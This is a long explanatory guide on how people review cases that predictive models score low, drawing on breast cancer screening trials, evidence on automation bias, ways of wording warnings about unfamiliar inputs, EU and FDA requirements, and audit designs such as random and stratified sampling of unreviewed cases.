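MASAI used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Its results may not hold elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. But when the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate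 the threshold. If such a shift lowers the scores and the threshold stays the same, more cancers will go to a single reader, or to none.

### When the software wrongly finds nothing

A remaining reader may also be less likely to find a cancer after the software has found nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then examined the same cases with it six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the software had missed the cancer in 14 of them. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

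Eye-tracking data suggest why. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the software had not marked them. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) adds that the software changed readers' search patterns only when it was wrong.

The experiment was small, and its researchers deliberately included far more software errors than a clinic would see. All the readers also used AI in the second round, so the design can't completely separate the effect of AI from the effect of the order of the rounds. Even a fall this large is compatible with MASAI's results. If software fails to mark 10 of every 100 cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about three more cancers. They would find as many extra cancers among the other 90 if their sensitivity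 on those rose by 3.6 points. Average results can therefore improve while the patients whose cancers the software misses do worse.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a smaller effect across all kinds of cases. Half of the mammograms in the study came from women with cancer. AI lowered readers' sensitivity from 81% to 75% but raised their specificity from 67% to 86%. When radiologists first read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. People evidently read differently when they expect many cancers, so an effect measured in such an experiment may not be the same size in a clinic.

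The same sensitivity to prevalence could make low-scored scans harder to read well. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe as saying that readers miss more cancers as cancers become rarer. If 13% of cancers fall among the 90% of scans with lower scores, cancer is about one-seventh as common in those scans as in screening overall. A single reader would then examine a long series of almost entirely normal scans, knowing that the software had found little in them. No trial described here measured this effect separately.

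Other evidence suggests that readers don't defer to software more than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists gave the second opinion after either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because its threshold produced more false alarms. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same bad advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A colleague's all-clear may therefore be as dangerous as an AI's, but in ordinary double reading the two radiologists read independently, so the second doesn't see the first's opinion.

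### Why it can make sense to skip some reviews

Organisations give low-scored cases less attention mainly because they don't have enough staff. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases of violence against women arrive there every day, and that protecting every victim would be impossible. Allegheny seems to investigate as many cases as its resources allow, so investigating one family usually means not investigating another. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, and radiologists spend most of their reading time on those mammograms.

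A score that ranks cases well helps staff use limited time better. Suppose police could give close protection to 10,000 more of the women in the VioGén table. Choosing them at random from the low group would reach one woman who would otherwise die that year, while choosing them from the medium group would reach three. This follows from the cost rule, even though most deaths are in the low group.

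Skipping some reviews may also improve the ones that remain. If the Norwegian figures apply to MASAI's procedure, the tenth of scans that get two readers would contain nearly nine times the usual share of cancers. Software can also direct radiologists' attention within a scan. In an eye-tracking study reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), it helped them find more cancers and spend more of their time on suspicious areas.

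Staff can also use a score to decide who gets another review after an earlier one has cleared them. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than one-fifth of the rate among those who did not. Because the score is used only to add a review, a woman with a low score still gets the care she would have had anyway.

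Skipping human review can save less time than expected. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) found that replacing one of Norway's two screening readers would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they take just 30 to 60 seconds to read a mammogram and have many other duties. Removing the last reader from low-scored scans would probably save a similarly modest amount of time, and nobody would be left to notice a cancer that the software had missed.

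## Wording the output and meeting the rules on what it must say

Allegheny's hotline workers probably caught wrong scores partly because they had heard the allegation themselves. Many other reviewers know less about a case before they see its score, so the wording on the screen has more influence on what they do next.

### One complaint, four messages

Suppose the invented office handles tenants' complaints. One tenant writes that a heat pump installed last month hisses, frosts over and keeps tripping the electricity. The model was trained on thousands of complaints about gas boilers and none about heat pumps. It gives this complaint a 3% chance of needing action, which is too low for review, but an OOD detector flags it and the system sends it to a reviewer. The builder could show the reviewer any of these messages.

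| Version | Text on the screen |
| --- | --- |
| Score only | Chance of needing action: 3%. |
| Score with "low confidence" | Chance of needing action: 3%. Confidence: low. |
| Score with the reason | Chance of needing action: 3%. This score may be too low or too high, because the model has not learned from any complaints about heat pumps. |
| No score, with the reason and next step | No score. The model has not learned from any complaints about heat pumps. Read the whole complaint, then phone the tenant today and ask about smoke, burning smells and loss of heating. |

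The reviewer can conclude from the score alone that the model ranks this complaint low. If the model is calibrated, about 3 in 100 complaints with this score need action. But the reviewer can't tell whether this complaint resembles the others or why it is on the list, and may mistake it for a routine check.

A reviewer who sees "low confidence" knows that the score is doubtful, but not how doubtful, or whether the problem is in the tenant's letter, the model or its training data. Some reviewers might even read "low confidence" as "low risk". The message only suggests looking more carefully, which most reviewers probably think they already do.

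From the third message, the reviewer can conclude that the 3% isn't based on any experience of heat pumps, and that someone who knows about heat pumps would be a better guide. This doesn't mean the complaint is urgent, since 232 of the office's 250 low-scored unfamiliar cases need no action. The 3% also stays on the screen and may still influence the reviewer.

The fourth message gives the same reason and removes that influence. The reviewer can't learn how the model would have ranked the complaint, but losing a low score seems to matter little, because its main effect is to make people stop looking. The next step also has to be manageable. With the detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar cases, "phone today" would mean up to 638 extra calls a week.

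The fourth message will probably work best for this complaint, since the reviewer can phone the tenant. The third makes more sense when the reviewer has nothing else to go on, or when past cases show that the scores still help. Only a trial with the office's own reviewers could settle this.

### Words or numbers

A builder might prefer to write "very unlikely to need action" instead of 3%. Much of the research on how people read such phrases uses reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

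Lay readers in 24 countries took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The ranges also overlap confusingly. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, but a reader could reasonably assume it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

If reviewers read the office's messages in the same way, some would take "very unlikely" to mean a risk well above 10%. That mistake is fairly safe for a low score, but the same tendency would make "very likely" sound less urgent than it should. Either way, the size of the error would depend on the reader rather than the case.

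Readers came closer to the IPCC's meaning, and distinguished its probability phrases better, when each sentence included the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The position of the range also matters. In a test of 924 people with the probability phrases that American intelligence agencies use, people's readings matched the official meaning 66% of the time when the range was in brackets in the sentence, compared with 32% when they saw no ranges. A link to a table and a pop-up explanation helped much less. A definition of "low confidence" on a help page would probably go unread as well.

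None of this makes the number more trustworthy. "Very unlikely (3%)" is clearer than "very unlikely", but for the heat pump, the 3% is still an unsupported estimate.

### Percentages or frequencies

The breast cancer example described earlier can be restated as frequencies. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the test detects 8 of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy women. So 107 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer. The percentages (80%, 90% and 1%) contain the same information, but people get such problems right more often when they see counts, although many still get them wrong.

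Frequencies have another advantage when the input is unfamiliar. They prompt the builder to specify what is being counted, and a builder who tries to write "3 in 100 complaints like this one" will notice that the training data contain no such complaints. This is easier to overlook with a percentage.

Once the office has reviewed enough flagged cases, it can also explain the warning by reporting how often those cases needed action. With the 80% detector, about 24 in 1,000 low-scored cases with a flag need action, compared with about 2 in 1,000 without one. A reviewer could learn more from "low-scored cases with this warning need action about ten times as often as others" than from "confidence: low". Builders should use the same denominator in such comparisons. If the two rates are written as "1 in 42" and "1 in 423", a hurried reader may think the second is higher because 423 is the bigger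 number.

The rate describes flagged cases in general, though. It would still say little about the first complaint of an entirely new kind.

### "Low risk" and "no further action"

A label such as "low risk" makes a score look like a fact about the case. The judge who refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order cited such a label, "negligible", which VioGén no longer has. The label "no further action" goes beyond describing the case, because it presents a decision that nobody has made.

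Labels more accurate than "low risk" are easy to write. "Scored below the review threshold" describes what the model did, and "not reviewed by a person" shows later readers that no one has checked the case. The second label matters most when the file moves between organisations, because a social worker who finds "low risk" in a record from the housing office may assume that a colleague checked the case.

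For an unfamiliar case, the label should not come from the score; "Not assessed" would be better. A green "low risk" badge with a small warning underneath gives the reviewer two contradictory messages, and the badge is easier to see.

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

A reviewer can see the warning before reading the case, beside the score, or after recording a judgement. If the warning is beside the score, the reviewer sees it at the same time as the number it is supposed to correct. A warning after the judgement comes too late to bias the reviewer's first reading or make it more careful, and a busy reviewer may not want to reopen a finished case.

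Separating the warning from the score therefore seems sensible. The reviewer would first see why the case is unusual, then read the case and record a judgement, and then see the score, if the system shows one. The office could measure how much low scores influence reviewers by counting how often they change their judgements after seeing one.

The extra step takes time, which would be poorly spent on familiar cases if the model is good at those. Limiting the step to flagged cases saves time, but the order of the screens then reveals that a case is flagged, so reviewers will learn to respond to the flag even if they never read the message.

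### Whether to name the unfamiliar feature

A reason such as "The model has not learned from any complaints about heat pumps" is useful because the reviewer can check it and act on it. A rule can supply this kind of reason, but a general detector often can't. The Mahalanobis distance of a scan may combine about a thousand internal features, none of which has a name a radiologist would recognise.

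Even with only two measurements, attributing a warning to one of them can mislead. If a patient's blood pressure is 160/60, a message that identifies the 60 as the cause would lead the doctor to check a reading that may be correct. "This combination of readings is rare in the training data" is accurate, though less helpful.

Naming a feature may also narrow the reviewer's attention. Someone told that the heat pump is unusual may concentrate on it and miss a sentence about a child with asthma. Shin found something similar in language models given a narrow task, but it is not yet known whether warnings affect reviewers this way. A builder can reduce the risk by asking the reviewer to read the whole case, as in the fourth message.

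When a detector can't give a reason for flagging a case, the builder should say so in the warning, for example with "The software flagged this case as unusual but cannot identify the reason." An invented explanation would be worse, because the reviewer might check it, find nothing wrong and then trust the score.

### How often people override alerts

Hospitals have long experience with frequent warnings from electronic prescribing software, which may alert doctors to an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous combination of drugs. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these drug safety alerts.

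Overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescriptions, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts, and that about 53% of the overrides they examined were appropriate. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about kidney function. The overall override rate therefore doesn't show whether the overridden alerts were unnecessary, as many of the allergy alerts evidently were, or deserved a response, as most of the kidney alerts did.

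These alerts come from fixed rules about drugs, and the studies are old, so the percentages may not apply to OOD warnings, but the conditions that encourage overriding do. In the invented office, only one in 42 of the flagged low-scored cases needs action. A reviewer could handle a full day's warnings without finding one that needed action, and might reasonably start to dismiss them quickly.

If reviewers dismissed 90% of these warnings at random, they would find one or two of the 15 misses they could have found. The weekly saving from the detector would fall from about 890 reviews to about 89, even though its AUROC would not change.

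Better wording can't make up for too many warnings, but a builder can send fewer by using the stricter cut-off described earlier. Repeated warnings with the same cause can go to one person. If 40 complaints about heat pumps arrive in a week, a manager needs to know that the model doesn't cover heat pumps, and a rule can send the complaints to the right team without 40 separate messages. Warnings that are certain, such as "patient is 9; model covers adults", should look different from a detector's guesses, so that reviewers don't learn to dismiss both.

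### What the EU requires

The European and American texts discussed below mostly call for general information about a system's limits. None of them requires a warning for each unfamiliar input, although one American guidance document comes close for some kinds of input.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is for. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The system must come with clear instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the required input data and the system's performance for particular groups of people.

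Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state. It also requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

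Article 14 asks for appropriate and proportionate measures but doesn't prescribe a particular one, so a provider could plausibly rely on training, monitoring of the whole system and a good manual instead of case-by-case warnings. There is a fair case that the article implies such warnings when a model returns only a number, because a reviewer can hardly notice an anomaly that the screen doesn't show.

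A manual can state that the model learned only from boiler complaints, but the reviewer then has to remember this, perhaps two years later, and notice that it applies to the complaint on the screen. General information also can't cover inputs nobody foresaw. A provider could therefore describe known limits as required while its reviewers still see only "3%".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties from the general date of 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review lists law enforcement and credit assessment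 in the first group and gives medical devices as an example of the second. Builders can check the current wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

A model that sorts repair complaints may not count as high-risk. The high-risk list includes tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén does this, but it is less clear whether a weighted sum of 35 answers is an "AI system" under the Act. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period.

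### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support tools fall outside that regulation. This final guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued earlier that month. It is not binding, and developers may use other approaches that satisfy the law.

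Software that analyses a medical image is always a device under this guidance, so the chest-scan model would be one. A tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can avoid regulation as a device, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. To avoid regulation, software must, among other legal conditions, let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA thinks such review is unlikely for urgent decisions, because people under time pressure depend more on automated advice. Its definition of this automation bias includes omission errors.

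The guidance recommends meeting this condition by showing in the output what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one example, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure also shows whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. In another, a tool for lung patients points out measurements that vary widely and days without step counts.

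This recommendation comes closer to an OOD warning than anything else in these texts. It clearly covers the blood pressure entered as 1,200, but it is less clear whether it covers the patient with 160/60, whose separate values are unremarkable. A developer could follow it with range and completeness checks alone. The guidance also advises against overloading clinicians and recommends putting the most relevant information first, which is a reason not to show every detector's rating on the screen.

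Under the guidance, tools that stay outside device regulation should support a clinician's judgement, not direct it. "No further action" looks more like a directive than a recommendation, so using that label may weaken a developer's case for an exemption. This is an inference, since the guidance doesn't discuss the label.

For software that is a device, the main text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It came out as a draft in January 2025 and was still listed as a draft on the FDA's website in July 2026. The final version is on the FDA's B-list of planned guidance, which has lower priority than its A-list. The FDA's related *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, but it covers how manufacturers plan later changes to their AI.

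The draft recommends that a device's labelling, including its instructions, describe all known limitations, the training data and the device's performance in important subgroups. In its example, a model was trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as a diagnosis. But if the model misses the rare form and returns a low score, nothing on the screen prompts the user to think of that limitation.

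The FDA also advises manufacturers to give users information when they need it, for example through on-screen alerts. It warns that badly designed explanations and visualisations can seriously mislead users. This supports testing messages that name an unfamiliar feature before relying on them.

For systems that withhold scores, the draft also recommends reporting how many cases the software rejects and repeating the analysis with those cases counted as failures, which is the worst case. Some devices reject low-quality images before the model processes them, and the rejected images may be the difficult ones. Suppose 100 patients have a skin disease, the software rejects 20 of their photographs, and the model detects the disease in 76 of the other 80. The manufacturer could report a sensitivity of 95%, but the figure is 76% if the rejected photographs count as failures. The same check would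 suit the fourth message about the heat pump, because a model that gives no score for its hardest cases will look more accurate than one that scores everything.

The draft also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. For instance, if a manufacturer knows that its model often misses a disease in children, it may have to stop the model from scoring children's scans, even if the manual describes the problem clearly.

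## Testing the warnings and auditing low-scored cases

A carefully worded warning about heat pumps is useless if the detector doesn't flag heat pumps or if reviewers ignore it. A builder can test for both problems before release. The low-scored cases need checking for as long as the system runs, because nobody normally reads them.

### Testing on places and periods left out of training

A good way to test an OOD detector is to leave out a whole hospital, the latest six months or a group such as patients under 18. The builder fits the model and detector on the remaining cases, then tests them on the part left out. Builders often test a model on a random fifth of their past cases, but this is a poor test of the detector because that fifth comes from the same hospitals, years and kinds of patient as the rest.

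Repeating this for each site shows how much results vary. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the average AUROC for telling cancers from healthy scans was about 0.89, but the 95% prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither publication year nor study design explained the spread, so a hospital can't assume it will get the average.

The builder can then run the whole system silently on live cases while people still read all of them. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's opinion. A silent run shows what happens to cases that the model scores low. This information is largely lost once the system starts withholding those cases from human readers.

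### Plotting error against the share of cases answered

If a system withholds the scores its detector rates as least reliable, the remaining scores should have a lower error rate. A plot of the error rate against the share of cases that still receive a score shows whether they do. The table gives some points on this plot for the low-scored cases in the invented office, using the detector described earlier at two cut-offs.

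| Low-scored cases withheld | Share still answered | Misses left | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 35 | 0.39% |
| 238, strict cut-off | 97.4% | 24 | 0.27% |
| 638, looser cut-off | 92.9% | 20 | 0.24% |
| 638 at random | 92.9% | 32.5 | 0.39% |

A useless detector would produce a flat line, as in the last row. In this example, withholding the first 2.6% of cases removes 11 misses, but withholding another 4.4% removes only four more. The builder should also draw a separate plot for each important group, because Jones and colleagues found that abstention can help on average while hardly helping the group with the most errors.

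### Testing reviewers and the model together

A detector can pass these tests without improving anyone's decisions. To measure its effect on decisions, the builder can randomly assign cases to reviewers who see no score, a score alone, or a score with a warning. Without the first group, the trial could show that adding a warning to the score helps, but not that reviewers decide better with either than with no score.

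*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula based on age and criminal history recommended whether to require cash bail, and the judge saw its output in 948 of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of those hearings and 69.9% of the others, but the error rate was unchanged.

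Such trials work even though nobody can observe what a person required to post bail would have done without it. Suppose that, in 1,000 hearings without the score, the judge releases 650 people without bail and 80 of them commit a new crime. In 1,000 hearings with the score, the judge releases 700 and 100 do. The score led to 20 more releases followed by a new crime and 30 more that were not (600 compared with 570). Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released without bail, so with the score the judge must have required bail unnecessarily about 30 fewer times.

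This reasoning assumes that seeing a score for one case doesn't affect decisions on others. In a busy office it might, because a reviewer who spends an hour on a flagged complaint has less time for the next one. Assigning whole teams or whole days to each condition reduces the problem but requires more cases.

Unfamiliar cases are so rare that an ordinary trial may contain too few to test the warnings. In the invented office's present queue, 12 unfamiliar cases a week need action. If a warning raised the share of these that reviewers catch from 60% to 80%, a two-group trial would need about 80 such cases per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than 13 weeks. The builder can speed this up by adding past unfamiliar cases with known outcomes to the queue. Some of these should be cases that needed no action, because otherwise reviewers could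 score perfectly by acting on every unfamiliar case. The added cases should also be a small part of the queue, since people read differently when they expect many positive cases. Someone also has to intercept reviewers' decisions on the added cases so that no one phones a tenant about an old complaint.

The set also has to include cases that the model gets wrong. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* included 95 cancers, but the software had missed only eight of them, which is enough to give only a very rough idea of how people respond to a false all-clear.

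The office should test the warnings with its own reviewers, because 20 of the 22 studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI system.

### What to record

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses | Whether reviewers catch unfamiliar cases that need action | The overall rate mostly reflects familiar cases |
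| Time per case | Whether a low score shortens the reading | Easy cases take less time anyway |
| Overrides | How often reviewers reject the score | Some overrides are mistakes |
| Reviews opened | Whether a referral leads to any reading at all | An opened file may go unread |

Averages can hide the effect of a low score. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a study in which software shortened the reading of chest X-rays by an average of 1.5 seconds. The reduction came only from X-rays on which the software had found nothing. Spending less time on these may be sensible, but they are also the X-rays on which a radiologist would have to catch anything the software missed.

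To judge overrides, the office needs the reviewer's first judgement, the model's advice, the final decision and the true outcome. It can then calculate how often reviewers who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often those who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Twenty of the 22 reliance studies collected a first judgement. But asking for one may make reviewers more careful, so if the finished system will show the score immediately, some test cases should also show it immediately.

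### Why the system looks accurate after release

After the model is released, the office learns whether a case needed action only if somebody reviews it. Its records for the week contain 165 cases that needed action, all referred by the model. Judged on these records, the model finds 100% of such cases, but the true figure is 82.5%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of the same name, which also uses bail decisions as an example. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the loan officers had approved a loan the model would have refused, but there were no records when the officers had refused a loan the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

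Retraining can make the blind spot worse. Suppose the office retrains its model and counts every unreviewed case as needing no action. The new training data contain 300 unfamiliar cases a week, of which 12 (4%) are recorded as needing action, although 30 (10%) actually did. The retrained model will therefore tend to score such cases lower and refer fewer of them, and the next set of records will understate the true rate even more.

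Leaving out the unreviewed cases would still give a misleading result, because 24% of the 50 reviewed unfamiliar cases needed action, compared with 7.2% of the 250 unreviewed ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with this kind of data, even when no unrecorded factor influenced the decisions. One common correction gives extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones. The office's rule drops every case below the threshold, so there are no reviewed low-scored cases to weight.

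Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others and so leaving more outcomes on record. It won't help the office either, because none of its reviewers reads low-scored cases.

A high rate of correct all-clears means little when the outcome is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a sample of 346 chest X-rays in which four patients had a collapsed lung. The software found only three of them, yet 99.7% of its all-clears were correct. The office's figure of 99.6% for its low-scored cases is equally uninformative.

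### Misses that come to light later

Some missed cases are discovered later, when a tenant complains again or a doctor diagnoses cancer a few months after a clear mammogram. The office should trace each of these cases to its original score, but they are not a representative sample of all misses.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women who had had breast surgery or had markers left by a biopsy. Doctors diagnosed 18 cancers in these women after a clear screening result. The software had given a low score to eight of the 18 original mammograms and had marked the right place in only three. Nine of the cancers were found on extra MRI scans, which the women were having anyway as part of high-risk surveillance. Similar cancers in women without those scans might have gone undetected for longer. The median delay before diagnosis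 was 239 days, so waiting for missed cases to return is also a slow way to notice a fault.

Counting only the cases that people found at the time overstates a model's performance even more. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, the lowest-scored 70% of examinations contained 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. That figure excludes interval cancers, which the software tended to score lower, as in the Norwegian data described earlier.

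However, a later diagnosis does not always mean that the screening missed a cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the original mammograms for 119 such cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classified eight of 46 cancers as clearly missed and another ten as showing slight but significant signs. An office that rereads its returning complaints should likewise separate those where the original letter contained a warning from those where the problem started later.

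### Reading a random sample

The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the low-scored cases. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* for software that would report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which British rules currently prohibit. They point out that hospitals could no longer check such X-rays through their usual audits of discrepancies between reports. They also doubt that voluntary error reports would make up for this, because few people report problems with medical devices.

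Lawyers already do something similar when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. In an "elusion test", they check a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over, according to ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute about neck-worn fans in which an agreed order required such a test. ACEDS also warns that testing only the discarded documents can overstate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends sampling the reviewed ones too. The same applies to the office, because a reviewer may have read a complaint and wrongly dismissed it.

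Reviewers shouldn't see a sampled case's score or know why they received the case. In a quality check described in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, raters didn't know which radiologist had written a report or whether AI had helped, and nobody rated their own work. An office can hide the audit's purpose by mixing the sampled cases into the normal queue.

Some predictions can't be checked by reading the file. A second officer who reads a VioGén questionnaire, for example, can't know whether the man will attack. An audit of such predictions has to follow a random sample of cases over time.

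### The British benefits audit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for early payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a published fairness assessment, says that staff receive both high-risk requests and requests from a control group. The staff see no risk rating and aren't told that the model referred a request. DWP uses this design routinely, and it is close to the one recommended above.

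The model was about three times as effective at finding fraud as the random control sample in 2024–25. This ratio doesn't show how much fraud the model missed. If the control sample represents all requests, the share of fraud the model catches is its advantage over random selection multiplied by the share of requests it refers. A model with a threefold advantage that refers 5% of requests would catch 15% of the fraud. In the invented office, the advantage is 8.25 and the model refers 10% of cases, so it catches 82.5% of the fraud. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the real model because DWP withheld the scale of the model's use from its *Universal Credit Advances Model* record of December 2025.

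The assessment found that, for some age groups, the model referred requests more often than it did for the comparison group, but its referrals were correct less often. DWP decided to retrain the model. However, both measures concern referrals, so neither would reveal a group whose fraud the model tends to miss. DWP also counts a refusal by its staff as confirmed fraud, so any mistakes they make affect the measured accuracy.

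### How many cases to read

If the office reads 100 low-scored cases chosen at random, it will probably find nothing. Each has a 35 in 9,000 chance of being a miss, so the probability that none of them is one is

(1 − 35/9,000)^100 ≈ 0.68

About two samples in three would give this result, and a manager could mistake it for proof of safety. A sample from the flagged low-scored cases is more informative, because about 2.4% of those are misses. If the office collects 100 flagged cases over several weeks, the probability of finding no misses is only about 9%.

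A sample without misses still sets an upper limit on the miss rate. Statisticians often use the highest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no misses. For a sample of n cases, this limit is about 3/n (the rule of three). Finding no misses in 100 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, or 270 misses a week in this office. To lower the limit to 0.4%, the office would have to read about 750 cases and find no misses.

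The office is unlikely to pass such a test, because its true rate is 0.39%. A sample of 750 should contain about three misses, which would put the limit at roughly 1%. A test of this size can confirm a rate below 0.4% only if the true rate is well below that. Before starting, the office should decide what rate it could accept and check that the planned sample has a good chance of showing that the true rate is no higher.

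### Weighting a stratified sample

The flagged cases are the best place to look for misses, but a sample drawn only from them says nothing about the rest. The office can sample both groups separately and then weight the results by the size of each group. Of its 9,000 low-scored cases, the detector flags 7.1% and leaves 92.9% unflagged. Suppose the office reads 200 flagged cases and finds five misses, and reads 800 unflagged ones and finds two. The estimated miss rate is

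0.071 × 5/200 + 0.929 × 2/800 ≈ 0.41%

which is about 37 misses a week, close to the true 35. Dividing all seven misses by all 1,000 readings would give 0.7%, or 63 a week, because flagged cases make up a fifth of the sample but only a fourteenth of the low-scored cases. The weighted estimate is also less certain than it looks. With only two misses found among the unflagged cases, the true weekly number in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 75.

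*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that the plain average of audited cases is biased when the chance of an audit depends on the score. In its simplest case, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each outcome equals its score, so the true average is 0.5. If auditors read every case above 0.5 and one in ten of the others, the average of what they read is 0.70. Weighting can correct this, but only if every range of scores has some chance of an audit.

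The selection within each group also has to be random. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026) describes a design that gives every case in a group the same chance of an audit, fixed in advance, and estimates the size of each group from a separate sample. Auditors who skip the 400-page files would make those chances unequal and might miss the complaints that the model had trouble reading.

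The office should count the misses and check what they have in common. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Advertisements labelled "remote" almost always were, so checking only those would not have revealed the problem. The model tended to miss remote jobs when a long advertisement mentioned remote work only once, and these jobs paid better than the ones it caught. It missed the largest number among kinds of job that are often remote, but its miss rate was slightly higher among other kinds. An office that looked only at miss rates would therefore place the problem in different kinds of job than one that looked only at counts.

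Audited cases can also go into the next training set, with the same weights. Retraining on referred cases alone would leave out outcomes for cases scored below the threshold.

### Watching for drift

Nash and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's performance in each subgroup and setting. The inputs, the scores and the share of cases flagged are available immediately. Audit results arrive later, but they are the only way to detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome (concept shift).

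Suppose the office's detector normally flags 725 of 10,000 cases a week. If only chance affects the count, it should stay between about 650 and 800 almost every week. If one housing association, which sends 500 of those cases, changes its complaint form and its flags double from 36 to 72, the total rises to 761, which is still within the normal range. The usual range for that association alone is about 19 to 54, so the change would stand out in its own count. Real complaints arrive in clusters, for instance after a cold night, so the office should widen these limits to match the variation in past weeks.

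A model update requires new checks even if the cases haven't changed. Bennett and colleagues warn that a detector's cut-off may perform worse after an update, and that resetting it requires finding new failures, which are scarce when the model is good. The office can run the old and new models side by side and read a sample of the cases that have dropped below the review threshold. A file of past misses is also useful, but the new model may fail on different cases, so the office also needs a fresh random sample.

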